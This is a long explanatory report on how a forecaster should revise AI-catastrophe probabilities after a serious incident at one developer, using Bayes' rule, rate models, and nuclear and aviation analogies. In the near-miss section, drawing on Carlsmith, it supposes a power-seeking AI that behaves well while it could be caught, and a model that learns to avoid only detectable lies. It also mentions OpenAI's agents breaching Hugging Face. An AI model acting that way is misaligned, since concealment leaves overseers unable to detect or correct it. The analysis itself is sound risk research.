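# How to update a forecast after a serious AI incident when only one developer changes its behaviour

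## The question and the terms it needs

A forecast of AI risk gives a probability of harm from artificial intelligence, such as a 5% chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe before a given date. A serious accident at a company that builds AI models ought to change that probability. But if an AI system at one company causes grave harm, or comes close to it, and that company pauses some of its training or adds safeguards while its competitors carry on as before, it is not obvious how far the forecast should move, or even in which direction.

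The accident raises the estimated risk because it happened under methods that competitors may well share, while the change of conduct lowers it because one company has presumably become safer. If every company had made the change, the reduction might easily have outweighed the increase, and if none had, there would be only the increase. When one company out of several changes, whether the forecast rises or falls depends on how much can be learned from the accident about the other companies and how much of the total risk one company can remove.

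Informed people disagree about whether a serious AI incident should raise or lower a forecast of catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week exercise in 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of the sceptics being superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). Participants estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, then estimated it again supposing that a particular event had happened by 2030. One such event was a pair of AI-caused disasters with large and rising numbers of deaths. The sceptics' median was 1.30% if the disasters happened and 0.10% if they did not. The concerned group's median was 17% with the disasters and 23.38% without them.

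The exact figures are unreliable. The groups were tiny, the researchers inferred the "did not happen" figures from other answers, and on a second version of the question the concerned group's median was higher with the disasters (37% against 23.33%). Still, the 17% has a plausible explanation. The sceptics were waiting for real demonstrations of danger, and the disasters would provide one. The concerned participants already believed in the danger, so they may have learned more from how the world would react. Six of them lowered their forecasts during the exercise, and three of the six said they did so partly because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's model GPT-4.

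### What the words mean

In this report, a *developer* is a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. A *serious incident* is a real event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, short of the catastrophe being forecast.

That definition does not depend on whether anyone noticed an incident, and attention is a poor guide to whether one meets it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay of August 2026, contrasts two cases. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, fifteen state attorneys general and the leaders of a congressional subcommittee quickly wrote to OpenAI. The previous winter, an attacker used the AI models Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. AI did around three quarters of the work, but hardly anyone in AI policy reacted to the attack.

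The term *warning shot* is harder to define because sources use it differently. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) counts an event as a warning shot only if it makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant actors more concerned. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does not require this effect. He uses the term for cases in which fairly weak AI systems seek power that nobody intended them to have, and people notice and correct it. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* requires increased concern, as Kokotajlo does, and mentions that some writers reserve the term for events with disastrous consequences such as mass death.

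If the definition of "warning shot" includes the reaction to an incident, then saying there has been one reports both the incident and the reaction, which may move a forecast in opposite directions. Here, "warning shot" therefore means a serious incident taken as evidence of worse to come, whether or not anybody changes course afterwards.

A *response* is a risk-affecting change in a developer's behaviour after an incident, such as pausing training or adding a safeguard. A statement of regret doesn't count, and a promise counts only once someone acts on it. Even a real change can reduce the risk less than it appears to. In Carlsmith's example, a developer penalises a system for lying, and the system may learn to avoid only the lies that get detected.

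*Spread* is the adoption of a response by developers other than the one that had the incident. In theory, fear alone may not produce it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything. In that model, a warning shot can raise the players' estimates of the damage while barely reducing the pressure to deploy first. Under some beliefs about their rivals, the players even speed up. A change in the payoffs, such as liability imposed from outside, would slow them. The result depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption, so it cannot establish that real developers will ignore each other's accidents. It does mean that a forecaster should not assume spread just because an incident was frightening.

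### The answer depends on the target

The *target* is the event whose probability someone is forecasting. A usable target specifies what has to happen, by when, and who has to cause it. Rosenberg and colleagues specified the first two. Their target was an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse below stated levels of population or world output. After an incident at a single developer, the right update depends mainly on whose actions the target covers.

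Take two questions that a newspaper might easily treat as one:

- Will the developer that had the incident cause a catastrophe in the coming year?
- Will any developer cause a catastrophe in the coming year?

Suppose there are five developers, and before the incident a forecaster gave each a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The incident seems to have come from a method they all use, so she raises each estimate to 2.5%. The developer that had the incident then overhauls its practices and halves its own risk, to 1.25%. Her forecast for that developer is now lower than before the incident, but her forecast that at least one of the five will cause a catastrophe is higher. Adding the five chances gives 10% before and 11.25% after (four times 2.5%, plus 1.25%). Addition slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, since two developers could fail in the same year,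 but that chance still rises.

Her two conclusions are consistent. Someone deciding whether to insure that one developer should be reassured, while someone worried about living through a catastrophe should be slightly more worried than before. Most people care about the risk from any developer, which is hard to reduce by improving one company. Carlsmith points out that when safety depends on caution, having more actors makes a failure more likely, because even if many are careful, some plausibly won't be.

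### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The probabilities in these forecasts are degrees of belief, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. A person who gives an event a 2% chance is about as confident of it as of drawing the one marked ball from a bag of fifty. Carlsmith called his own estimate, roughly 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, subjective and highly unstable, and a year later he had raised it above 10%. He still defends giving a number, because he argues that people who try to influence the future bet on it through their actions, even if they never state a forecast.

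Two people may hold different degrees of belief without either being irrational. The discipline comes in when evidence arrives. The probability that someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account is the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one third is odds of 1 to 2. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

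posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick and 18 of those test positive, while 80 are healthy and 24 of those test positive, so 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are sick, which is again about 43%.

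However horrifying an AI incident is, its weight as evidence for a hypothesis depends on how often such incidents would happen if the hypothesis were false. The same is true of a positive result on a medical test. Even if the test catches nine sick people in ten, a patient who tests positive can still be more likely healthy than sick, because the disease is uncommon and healthy people test positive fairly often.

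### Five developers

A worked example with five developers, alike in every respect that matters, shows how each event affects a forecast. Nobody knows whether the developers have a *shared weakness*, a cause of risk present at all of them, such as a common training method that goes wrong in the same way everywhere. A *developer-specific weakness*, such as a badly configured test, exists at only one developer. A shared weakness is plausible. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated without any coordination, for instance because making such systems safe is easy for all the developers or hard for all of them. He also treats early misbehaviour as evidence about the techniques that produced the system, and developers can share techniques.

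The target is a catastrophe caused by any of the five in the coming year. The forecaster's prior for the shared weakness is one third. The other assumptions, and what follows from them, are these:

| | With the shared weakness | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that a given developer causes a catastrophe next year | 4% | 1% |
| Chance that all five avoid one | 0.96⁵ = 81.54% | 0.99⁵ = 95.10% |
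| Chance that at least one causes one | 18.46% | 4.90% |
| Chance of a serious incident in the current year | 60% | 30% |

The starting forecast is the average of 18.46% and 4.90%, weighted by the prior:

(1/3 × 18.46%) + (2/3 × 4.90%) = 6.15% + 3.27% = 9.42%

Raising 0.96 and 0.99 to the fifth power assumes that, once we know whether the weakness exists, a catastrophe at one developer does not change the probability of a catastrophe at another. This is a simplification because rivals watch each other and react, which a fuller model would have to include.

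Each developer has a 2% chance of a catastrophe (a third of 4% plus two thirds of 1%). The chance of at least one catastrophe among the five is less than the 10% sum for two reasons. The first is the double counting already mentioned, since five independent risks of 2% combine to 9.61%. The second is the shared weakness, which lowers the chance further. In the worlds where it exists, two developers are more likely to fail in the same year, and a second failure adds nothing to the chance that there is at least one.

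These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A 9.42% chance within a single year is very high compared with the forecasts in Rosenberg and colleagues' exercise, where even the concerned group ended with a median of 20% for the whole period to 2100, though that forecast was for a far more extreme event than a catastrophe has to be. The figures are large and round so that the changes are easy to see, and readers can substitute their own and follow the same steps.

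The forecaster can learn from whether an incident occurs because, as the last row of the table shows, one is twice as probable with the weakness as without it, a likelihood ratio of 2. Before the year begins, she should put the probability of an incident at 40%, again by weighting the two columns. A year without an incident should slightly lower her probability that the weakness exists. This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, which requires today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts she may hold later.

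After an incident and a response, a forecaster needs to separate what the events reveal about the risk from what the response does to it. Most published conditional forecasts combine the two. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could read their questions as asking for an "all-else-equal" answer, which covers only what an event would cause, or an "all-things-considered" answer, which also covers what the event would indicate about the state of the world. The researchers think most participants gave the second kind. In their example, new regulations might lower the risk, but hearing of them could still make a forecaster more worried, because governments may have passed them in reaction to something alarming.

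The concerned group's answers about a six-month pause show how much this can matter. Their median was 9% if the pause happened and 21.75% if it did not. The pause itself may account for some of that gap, but some may exist because a world able to agree on a pause is probably also better at handling AI in other ways. The two medians don't show how much of the gap comes from each, so the gap is not an estimate of the benefit of pausing for six months.

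For the five developers, the two effects are easy to separate because they change different numbers. Evidence from the events changes the one-third probability that the shared weakness exists, and therefore the forecast for all five. The response changes the 4% and the 1%, but only for the developer that responds.

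## What one incident says about the risk at every developer

When one of the five developers has a serious incident, the forecaster first revises her probability that all five have the shared weakness. She multiplies her prior odds of 1 to 2 by the likelihood ratio of 2 and gets 1 to 1, so she now thinks the weakness is as likely to exist as not.

Her forecast is still a weighted average of the 18.46% chance of a catastrophe with the weakness and the 4.90% chance without it. Only the weights have changed:

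(1/2 × 18.46%) + (1/2 × 4.90%) = 11.68%

The forecast was 9.42% before the incident, so it has risen by about a quarter. Each developer's own chance of causing a catastrophe has gone from 2% to 2.5%, even for the four that had no incident.

A year with no incident has a 40% chance if the weakness exists and a 70% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4/7. The odds of the weakness fall to 2 to 7, which is a probability of 2/9, and the forecast falls to 7.91%. Weighted by the 40% chance of an incident and the 60% chance of a quiet year, the two possible forecasts average 9.42%, which is the original forecast, as conservation of expected evidence requires. A forecaster who plans to raise her number after an incident but leave it alone after a quiet year has made a mistake, because her forecast could then rise but never fall.

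This calculation doesn't include the incident's severity, which matters to the update only if severe incidents favour one hypothesis more strongly than mild ones do. Suppose thieves steal an employee's password and use it to make a model attack a hospital, and people die. If that kind of theft is just as likely whether or not the developers' training methods are flawed, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 2 and the forecast stays at 9.42%. The deaths are then no evidence of a flaw in training, but they may be strong evidence about something else, such as how carefully AI companies guard their passwords. A forecaster who thinks that matters should add it to her model as a separate hypothesis.

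### Shared causes and specific causes

The likelihood ratio of 2 applies when the forecaster knows only that an incident has happened. Once investigators find the cause, the forecaster can estimate the risk much more accurately.

The 60% chance of an incident when the shared weakness exists has two sources. Suppose developer-specific weaknesses give a 30% chance of an incident somewhere in the industry each year, whether or not the shared weakness exists. The shared weakness, if it exists, adds an independent chance of 3/7, or about 43%. The chance of avoiding both is 70% × 4/7, or 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of an incident.

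Now suppose investigators can always tell which kind of weakness caused an incident. If they trace one to the shared weakness, that weakness certainly exists, and the forecast rises to 18.46%. If they trace every incident of the year to developer-specific weaknesses, the shared weakness caused none of them. For the other developers, this is the same evidence as a year without incidents, so the forecast falls to 7.91%.

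After an incident, the chance of the bad finding is 5/14 (about 36%) and the chance of the good one is 9/14 (about 64%). Weighting the corresponding forecasts, 18.46% and 7.91%, by those chances gives 11.68% again. The forecast should therefore stay at 11.68% until the investigators report. On these assumptions, their report will more likely than not lower it to below its pre-incident level. Real investigators can't always tell which finding is correct, and the less they can tell, the closer the forecast should stay to 11.68%.

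Aviation has an example of a shared cause. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of dangerous events from pilots across the United States. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. That distance was therefore probably too short, and every airline was using it. A single airline with one such report might have treated it as an isolated event. (The warning never reached the right people at the aviation regulator, which acted only after several accidents.) However, analysts can't use the system's data to identify a problem that exists at only one airline, because the system removes airlines' names from the reports to encourage pilots to file them.

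By the same reasoning, these findings about an AI incident would point to a shared cause:

- The developer was following ordinary industry practice when the incident happened.
- The faulty part, such as a training method or a piece of outside software, is one that its rivals also use.
- Rivals' models do the same thing when someone puts them in the same situation. This is probably the most useful finding, because it doesn't depend on anybody's theory of what went wrong.
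- Rivals turn out to have had smaller incidents of the same kind and kept quiet about them.

An incident is more likely to have a cause specific to one developer if that developer had skipped a precaution its rivals take, or if rivals' models behave properly under the same conditions.

An incident can have both kinds of cause, and the specific one is usually easier to find. A badly configured test may explain how a model reached the internet but not why it then attacked another company. If investigators stop at the configuration, the forecaster will wrongly dismiss the incident as one developer's bad luck. Engineers study *precursors*, the events and conditions that lead up to accidents, partly to learn about deeper mechanisms. Maggio, Groen and colleagues, in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, contrast generic failure statistics with anomalies in a particular system,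 which show the failure mechanisms at work in that system. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a precursor may reveal a previously unknown way of failing. It may also show that the risk model wrongly treats two faults as independent, if they keep occurring together more often than the model predicts.

### How far one event moves an estimated rate

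So far the forecaster has asked a yes-or-no question about a weakness, but she may prefer to estimate a rate, such as the number of serious incidents per developer-year (one developer operating for one year). A standard method for this is the gamma-Poisson model. The Poisson part assumes that incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate. The gamma part describes the forecaster's uncertainty about that rate, using a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b*.

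Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, interpret the parameters in a helpful way: the forecaster's prior knowledge leads her to expect *a* accidents in *b* years of operation. Her estimate of the rate is therefore *a*/*b*. If she then observes *y* events in *E* further years, she adds them on:

new estimate = (*a* + *y*) / (*b* + *E*)

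A forecaster whose prior has a shape of 2 and a rate of 20 expects 2/20, or 0.10, incidents per developer-year. If the five developers then have one incident between them in a year, her estimate rises to 3/25, or 0.12.

A second forecaster has a shape of 0.2 and a rate of 2. He also expects 0.10 incidents per developer-year, so his published forecast is the same as hers. But the same incident raises his forecast to 1.2/7, or 0.17. His prior was worth only two developer-years of experience, so the five new ones make up most of what he knows, whereas they make up a fifth of what she knows. If the year had passed without an incident, her forecast would have fallen to 0.08 and his to 0.03. Neither of them is overreacting or underreacting. One event causes a large update only if the forecaster knew little beforehand, and readers can't tell from the published forecast how much the forecaster knew.

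These estimates assume that all five developers have the same rate. If their rates are unrelated, an incident at one gives no information about the others. In *Risk Assessment of Extreme Events*, Zimmerman and Bier distinguish *state-of-knowledge uncertainty*, which is not knowing a risk level that may be the same for every facility, from *population variability*, which is real difference between facilities. If facilities differ a lot and their risks are well known, it makes sense to concentrate on the riskiest ones. If they look alike and nobody is sure how risky any of them is, the facility with the highest estimate may not be the most dangerous, and it may be better to spread the effort across all of them.

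Developers of frontier AI are presumably similar in many ways but not identical. Statisticians handle such cases with a *hierarchical model*, in which each developer has its own incident rate but all the rates come from a common distribution, which is itself uncertain. An incident changes the estimate for the developer that had it. It also changes the estimate of the common distribution a little, and therefore the estimates for every other developer. This is called *partial pooling*. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, use a hierarchical model to estimate the risk of major industrial accidents, which are too rare for conventional statistics.

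A simple version shows the effect. The first forecaster (shape 2, rate 20) thinks it equally likely that the developers have one common rate and that each has its own. Then comes the year with one incident:

| Assumption | Estimated rate at the developer that had the incident | Estimated rate at each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Before the year | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| One common rate | 0.120 | 0.120 |
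| Five separate rates | 0.143 | 0.095 |
| Unsure which, 50% each beforehand | 0.132 | 0.107 |

With separate rates, the estimates for the other four developers fall slightly because each has had a year without an incident. In the last row, the incident raises those estimates slightly more than the quiet year lowers them. Someone who is unsure how alike the developers are should therefore become noticeably more worried about the developer that had the incident and slightly more worried about the rest.

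### The case for hardly updating at all

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that people should change their beliefs very little after a single shocking event. His main example is the dispute over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose that before the pandemic, someone thought the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic was equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade, which averages to about 21%. Learning that COVID-19 was a leak would make the 33% figure about 76% likely and raise the forecast for the next decade to 27.5%. Learning that it was not would lower the forecast to about 20%. Alexander says that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the answer to the dispute shouldn't matter much.

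He thinks people could have handled the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the same way. They might have fitted a curve to the record of smaller attacks and concluded that an enormous attack would come perhaps once in fifty years. They could then have spent a suitable amount on counter-terrorism beforehand and kept spending the same amount after the attack.

Another of his examples shows why some terrible news has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He estimates that in a community of 10,000 people, about 1,000 will have sexually harassed someone at some point. A report that one member has done so is therefore almost certain to emerge eventually whether the community is good or bad, so it is almost no evidence of which it is. The same applies to AI if the news is only that some developer has had some incident in the past decade. When and how an incident happened is more informative.

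Alexander also says that people who update as hard as possible on each event will keep swinging back and forth. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, critics told the effective altruism movement to call out deceptive chief executives early, even without conclusive proof, and to insist on strong company boards. After the OpenAI board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, the lessons reversed, and the movement was supposed to accuse nobody without conclusive proof and to be wary of strong boards.

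He allows several exceptions. A city hit by a hurricane needs help, whether or not the hurricane is evidence about the climate. An event can prompt people to consider years of data they had neglected. It can also reveal that their model was wrong, for example if terrorist attacks turn out to be the work of a group the model left out. Some events are so improbable on a person's existing views that a single one should change those views a great deal. Others are not draws from a distribution, for example when a spouse cheats at the first opportunity and the other partner learns something about them.

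The objection he takes most seriously concerns coordination. Hollywood insiders already knew that powerful men were abusing women, so they should have learned little from the revelations about the producer Harvey Weinstein. But the revelations made the abuse *common knowledge*, meaning everyone knew that everyone else knew. People who had wanted to act could now expect support, so they acted. If an AI incident works like this, it may change people's behaviour far more than it should change their beliefs, and a forecaster would have to account for the two separately.

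Alexander's advice is sound for someone who did the work in advance. He keeps returning to things that have happened many times, such as mass shootings, where one more case barely changes the total. Serious AI incidents don't have that kind of history. His 27.5% also depends on a choice that is easy to overlook, which is that both of his theories already treated leaks as fairly common. The update looks very different for someone who had thought leaks might be rare:

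| Theories held before the event | Forecast before | Forecast after one event |
|---|---|---|
| 33% and 10% per decade, equally likely | 21.5% | 27.7% |
| 33% and 1% per decade, equally likely | 17% | 32% |
| 33% and 1% per decade, with 90% confidence in the 1% | 4.2% | 26% |

(The top row differs slightly from Alexander's figures because he rounded.) The person in the bottom row was nearly sure that leaks were rare, and after one leak her forecast should be about six times as high. Alexander would presumably agree, because he makes an exception for improbable events. For AI, though, that exception covers a lot of people. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' exercise thought existential catastrophe was thirteen times as likely if a pair of AI-caused disasters occurred as if they did not. That is roughly what one would expect from people who had been confident that such disasters wouldn't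 happen and were ready to admit a mistake, so it need not be a sign of panic.

### What Fukushima did to the estimates

Nuclear power is a harder test, because here the forecasters had decades of data and still couldn't agree on what one accident meant.

The triple meltdown at Fukushima in March 2011 set off a public argument about the odds of another. Two months later, a French engineer and an economist divided the four reactor explosions to date (one at Chernobyl, three at Fukushima) by 14,000 reactor-years of experience, then multiplied by 143 European reactors and 30 years. They got 1.22, so they declared an accident in Europe a statistical certainty. But a probability can't exceed 1, as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out. The 1.22 was an expected number of accidents. The official risk models had problems too. One American estimate implied a single core meltdown in 50,000 reactor-years,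 while the world had seen ten in about 14,500.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated the yearly rate of core meltdowns per reactor with the data up to 2010, then added 2011 and estimated it again. They counted Fukushima as one accident and repeated the exercise with four models:

| Model | Rate per reactor-year to 2010 | Rate including 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.00062 | 0.00067 | up 8% |
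| Gamma-Poisson | 0.00041 | 0.00044 | up 8% |
| Rate that declines steadily over time | 0.0000097 | 0.000032 | about 3 times as high |
| Rate that drifts, with recent years counting more | 0.000044 | 0.00195 | about 44 times as high |

Alexander looks right in the top two rows, where one more accident on top of nine, after more than fifty years of reactor operation, hardly changes the estimated rate. But these models treat a reactor of the 1960s and a reactor of 2010 as equally informative about the next accident, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque consider a serious flaw. Most of the meltdowns in their data happened early, when the industry was small and inexperienced. A model that allows for improvement gives a much lower accident rate for 2010, so a new accident is much more surprising under that model.

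The model in the last row goes further by giving older evidence less weight. Each year's evidence keeps 81% of its weight in the following year, so after five years it has about 36% left. Before Fukushima, the most recent meltdown in the data was at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. By 2010 that meltdown had only about 1% of its original weight, so the model gave another one a low probability just before Fukushima.

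The figure of 44 is hard to take at face value. The same paper's abstract gives a tenfold increase, which doesn't match the results table, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque concede that the larger figure could seem unrealistic. The direction of the result has held up better. The journal version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014), compares four models using three definitions of an accident and again finds a larger increase with the model that discounts the past than with the classic ones.

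Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's defence of a large update depends on whether other nuclear plants share the cause of the Fukushima accident. Evidence of earlier waves over ten metres high in the area came to light in the 1980s, after the plant was built, but the operator and a weak regulator ignored it. The two authors think it likely that other plants around the world also stand on hazardous sites that nobody has reassessed, under regulators that are no better. Someone who agrees should worry about those plants too, while someone who puts the accident down to an exceptional local earthquake and tsunami should worry mainly about the coast of Japan.

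Idaho National Laboratory's *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures* distinguishes two kinds of surprise. An accident may have a cause that nobody had recognised, or a familiar cause that was more likely than anyone had thought. Fukushima was closer to the second kind. The gamma-Poisson rule can handle a familiar cause, because the forecaster only has to revise a rate she was already estimating. An unrecognised cause is missing from her model, and recalculating within that model can't add it. The National Academy of Engineering warns that a single hidden flaw can make a technology much less safe than people had believed.

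More data does not necessarily settle these disputes. Five years after the accident, Bizet and Lévêque's *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (2016) still reported no consensus on the probability of a major accident. For a fleet of 400 reactors, the historical record suggested one every 25 years, and the engineers' risk models suggested one every 2,500. Frontier AI has a far shorter record, and its systems change much faster than reactors do. A year without a serious incident involving 2022's models is weak evidence about 2026's models. That is a reason to discount old data heavily, and so to update more on new incidents than Alexander recommends, though the 44 shows how easily a forecaster can overdo it.

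### Near misses and quiet years

A serious incident, as defined here, stops short of the catastrophe. The incident is therefore partly good news, because something prevented the worst. The five-developer example leaves out the good news. It fixes the chance of a catastrophe at 4% or 1% per developer, so the incident changes only the probability of the weakness.

*Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* (Grilo, 2024) defines a high-risk year as one that contains either a near miss or a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then the chance that a year is high-risk, multiplied by the chance that a high-risk year turns catastrophic. Each near miss raises the first probability, because it suggests that dangerous years are common, but lowers the second, because another dangerous year has ended without disaster. A run of twenty high-risk years with only near misses is about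 375,000 times more likely if such years turn catastrophic 5% of the time than if they do so 50% of the time, so the near misses may never have been very close to catastrophe.

Grilo then multiplies the two numbers using a generalised version of Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from a count of past cases. With his standard starting values and ten years of observation, the results are:

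| Near-miss years out of ten | Chance that next year is high-risk | Chance that a high-risk year turns catastrophic | Chance of a catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 50% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 7.6% |

Near misses raise the estimated risk overall, but each one raises it by less than the one before. They raise it because they are evidence that dangerous years are frequent, not because a catastrophe is "overdue". AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* describes the "overdue" reasoning as a gambler's fallacy.

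The result also depends on the forecaster starting out equally ignorant about both numbers. Otherwise, the direction of the update depends on which number she is less sure of. If she already knows that one year in ten is high-risk, a near miss can only lower her estimate of how often such years end badly, from 50% to 33%. Her estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe then falls from 5% to 3.3%. If she knows how often high-risk years end badly but not how often they occur, a near miss can only raise her estimate of the yearly chance.

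For frontier AI she should probably be unsure of both, which favours a modest increase. An investigation can also refine this. If a safeguard stopped the system as intended, it has a fair chance of working next time. If the harm stayed small because an engineer happened to be looking at the right screen, it would be unwise to count on that again.

Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than accidents. Bier and Yi (1995) note in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* that data on near misses can help people estimate accident frequencies accurately when actual accidents are few. The National Academy of Engineering lists several famous disasters that followed near misses, including the fatal Concorde crash and the Paddington rail crash in London. Such cases aren't enough to show how well near misses predict disasters, because calculating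 a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often similar near misses led to nothing, and people rarely write reports about those.

In the example, a year without incidents lowers the forecast from 9.42% to 7.91%. Carlsmith gives a reason to lower it by less. An AI system that wants power and understands its situation has good reason to behave well while people could still catch and correct it. The most worrying kind of weakness would then produce few warning shots, so their absence would be weak evidence that the weakness isn't there.

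Suppose such concealment lowers the chance of an incident from 60% to 35% when the shared weakness is present, and the chance without the weakness stays at 30%. A quiet year then lowers the forecast only from 9.42% to 9.20%, and an incident raises it only to 9.90%, compared with 11.68% before. Anyone who dismisses quiet years for Carlsmith's reason must therefore also give less weight to the news of an incident alone. An incident that investigators trace to the shared weakness is an exception, and would still raise the forecast to 18.46%.

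## How much one developer's change lowers the total risk

After the incident, the forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 11.68%. The developer that had the incident changes how it works, but the other four do not change. To calculate how much this lowers the total risk, she needs a rule for combining the five developers' risks.

Write p₁ for the first developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, p₂ for the second's, and so on up to pₙ. The year ends safely only if every developer avoids a catastrophe. The first does so with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. If the risks are independent, the chance that they all do is the product of these numbers. Whatever remains is the chance that at least one developer fails:

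total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the sum of the individual risks, minus the product of every pair, plus the product of every group of three, and so on. For small risks the products are tiny, so the sum alone is a good approximation. Five risks of 4% add up to 20%. Subtracting the products of the ten pairs lowers this by 1.6 percentage points, and the remaining terms add back about 0.06, which gives the 18.46% that applies if the shared weakness exists. Five risks of 1% add up to 5%, and the exact answer is 4.90%.

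The example treats the developers' risks as independent only once we know whether the weakness exists, so the forecaster still has to calculate the total separately for each case and average the two. If she instead put each developer's average risk of 2.5% into the formula, she would get 11.89%. The error is small here, but it grows as the risks under the two hypotheses get further apart.

### One developer or all five

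Suppose the response halves the developer's risk for the whole year, from 4% to 2% with the weakness and from 1% to 0.5% without it.

With the weakness: 1 − (0.98 × 0.96⁴) = 16.76%

Without it: 1 − (0.995 × 0.99⁴) = 4.42%

The two are still equally likely, so the forecast is their average, 10.59%. The response has taken off 1.09 points. The incident had added 2.26, so the forecast is still well above the 9.42% from before the incident. More developers would have to act to bring it back down:

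| Developers that halve their risk | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 11.68% |
| 1 | 10.59% |
| 2 | 9.48% |
| 3 | 8.36% |
| 4 | 7.21% |
| 5 | 6.04% |

Three developers would have to halve their risk to bring the forecast back down to its earlier level. Even if one developer shut down for good and took its own risk to zero, the forecast would be 9.50%, still slightly higher than before the incident. On these numbers, no response by a single developer can cancel out the increase, because the incident raised the estimated risk from all five.

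### When one developer matters more

That conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the five developers are equally risky. Suppose instead that one of them carries 60% of the risk. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is 12% with the weakness and 3% without it, while each of the others has a 2% chance with the weakness and 0.5% without it. The individual risks still add up to 20% with the weakness and 5% without it, but the forecast rises only from 9.56% before the incident to 11.88% after it.

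The effect of a response depends heavily on which developer makes it. If the risky developer halves its risk, the forecast falls to 8.38%, well below where it started, but if one of the other four does so, the forecast falls only to 11.34%. The first thing to ask about a response is therefore how much of the total risk came from the developer that made it.

A developer might account for most of the risk because it is careless or because it is far ahead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an extreme version of the second case, in which two firms' technology may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and only the more advanced firm's technology affects the danger. If the real world worked like this, a response from a developer in third place would not lower the risk, while a response from the leader would lower it a great deal until another developer overtook it. If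 its rivals kept going at the same speed, a leader that stopped completely would hold the frontier still for about as long as its lead, whether that was six months or two weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a scenario called Plan C, which Scott Alexander summarised in July 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. One leading company builds up a lead of one to six months, then uses it to pause, do safety research and try to persuade everyone else. In his summary, some good research gets done, but it is rushed and inadequate.

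The truth is probably between the two pictures. A developer that is a little behind can still cause a catastrophe, but the most capable systems are presumably the most dangerous.

### How long the change lasts

The calculations so far assume that the developer's response lasts for the whole forecast period. Many responses are temporary pauses, so the forecaster multiplies the reduction by the share of the period that the pause covers. Halving one developer's risk for a year lowers the forecast by 1.09 points. Halving it for three months lowers the forecast by a quarter of that, to 11.41%. A two-week pause lowers it by 0.04 points, to 11.64%, a change that disappears when the forecast is rounded to a whole percentage.

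This assumes that the risk is the same in every week of the year. If models are getting more dangerous, a pause in January covers less than its share of the year's risk. The developer may also work faster after the pause to make up for lost time, which would move some of the risk to later in the year instead of removing it.

The reduction in risk also depends on which activity the developer stops. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger comes from developing new technology, so a firm that stops developing is safe from then on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger comes from having models more capable than current safety methods can handle, so existing models stay dangerous during a training pause until safety research catches up. If the second assumption is more realistic, a training pause lowers the risk much less when the developer's current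 models are still running.

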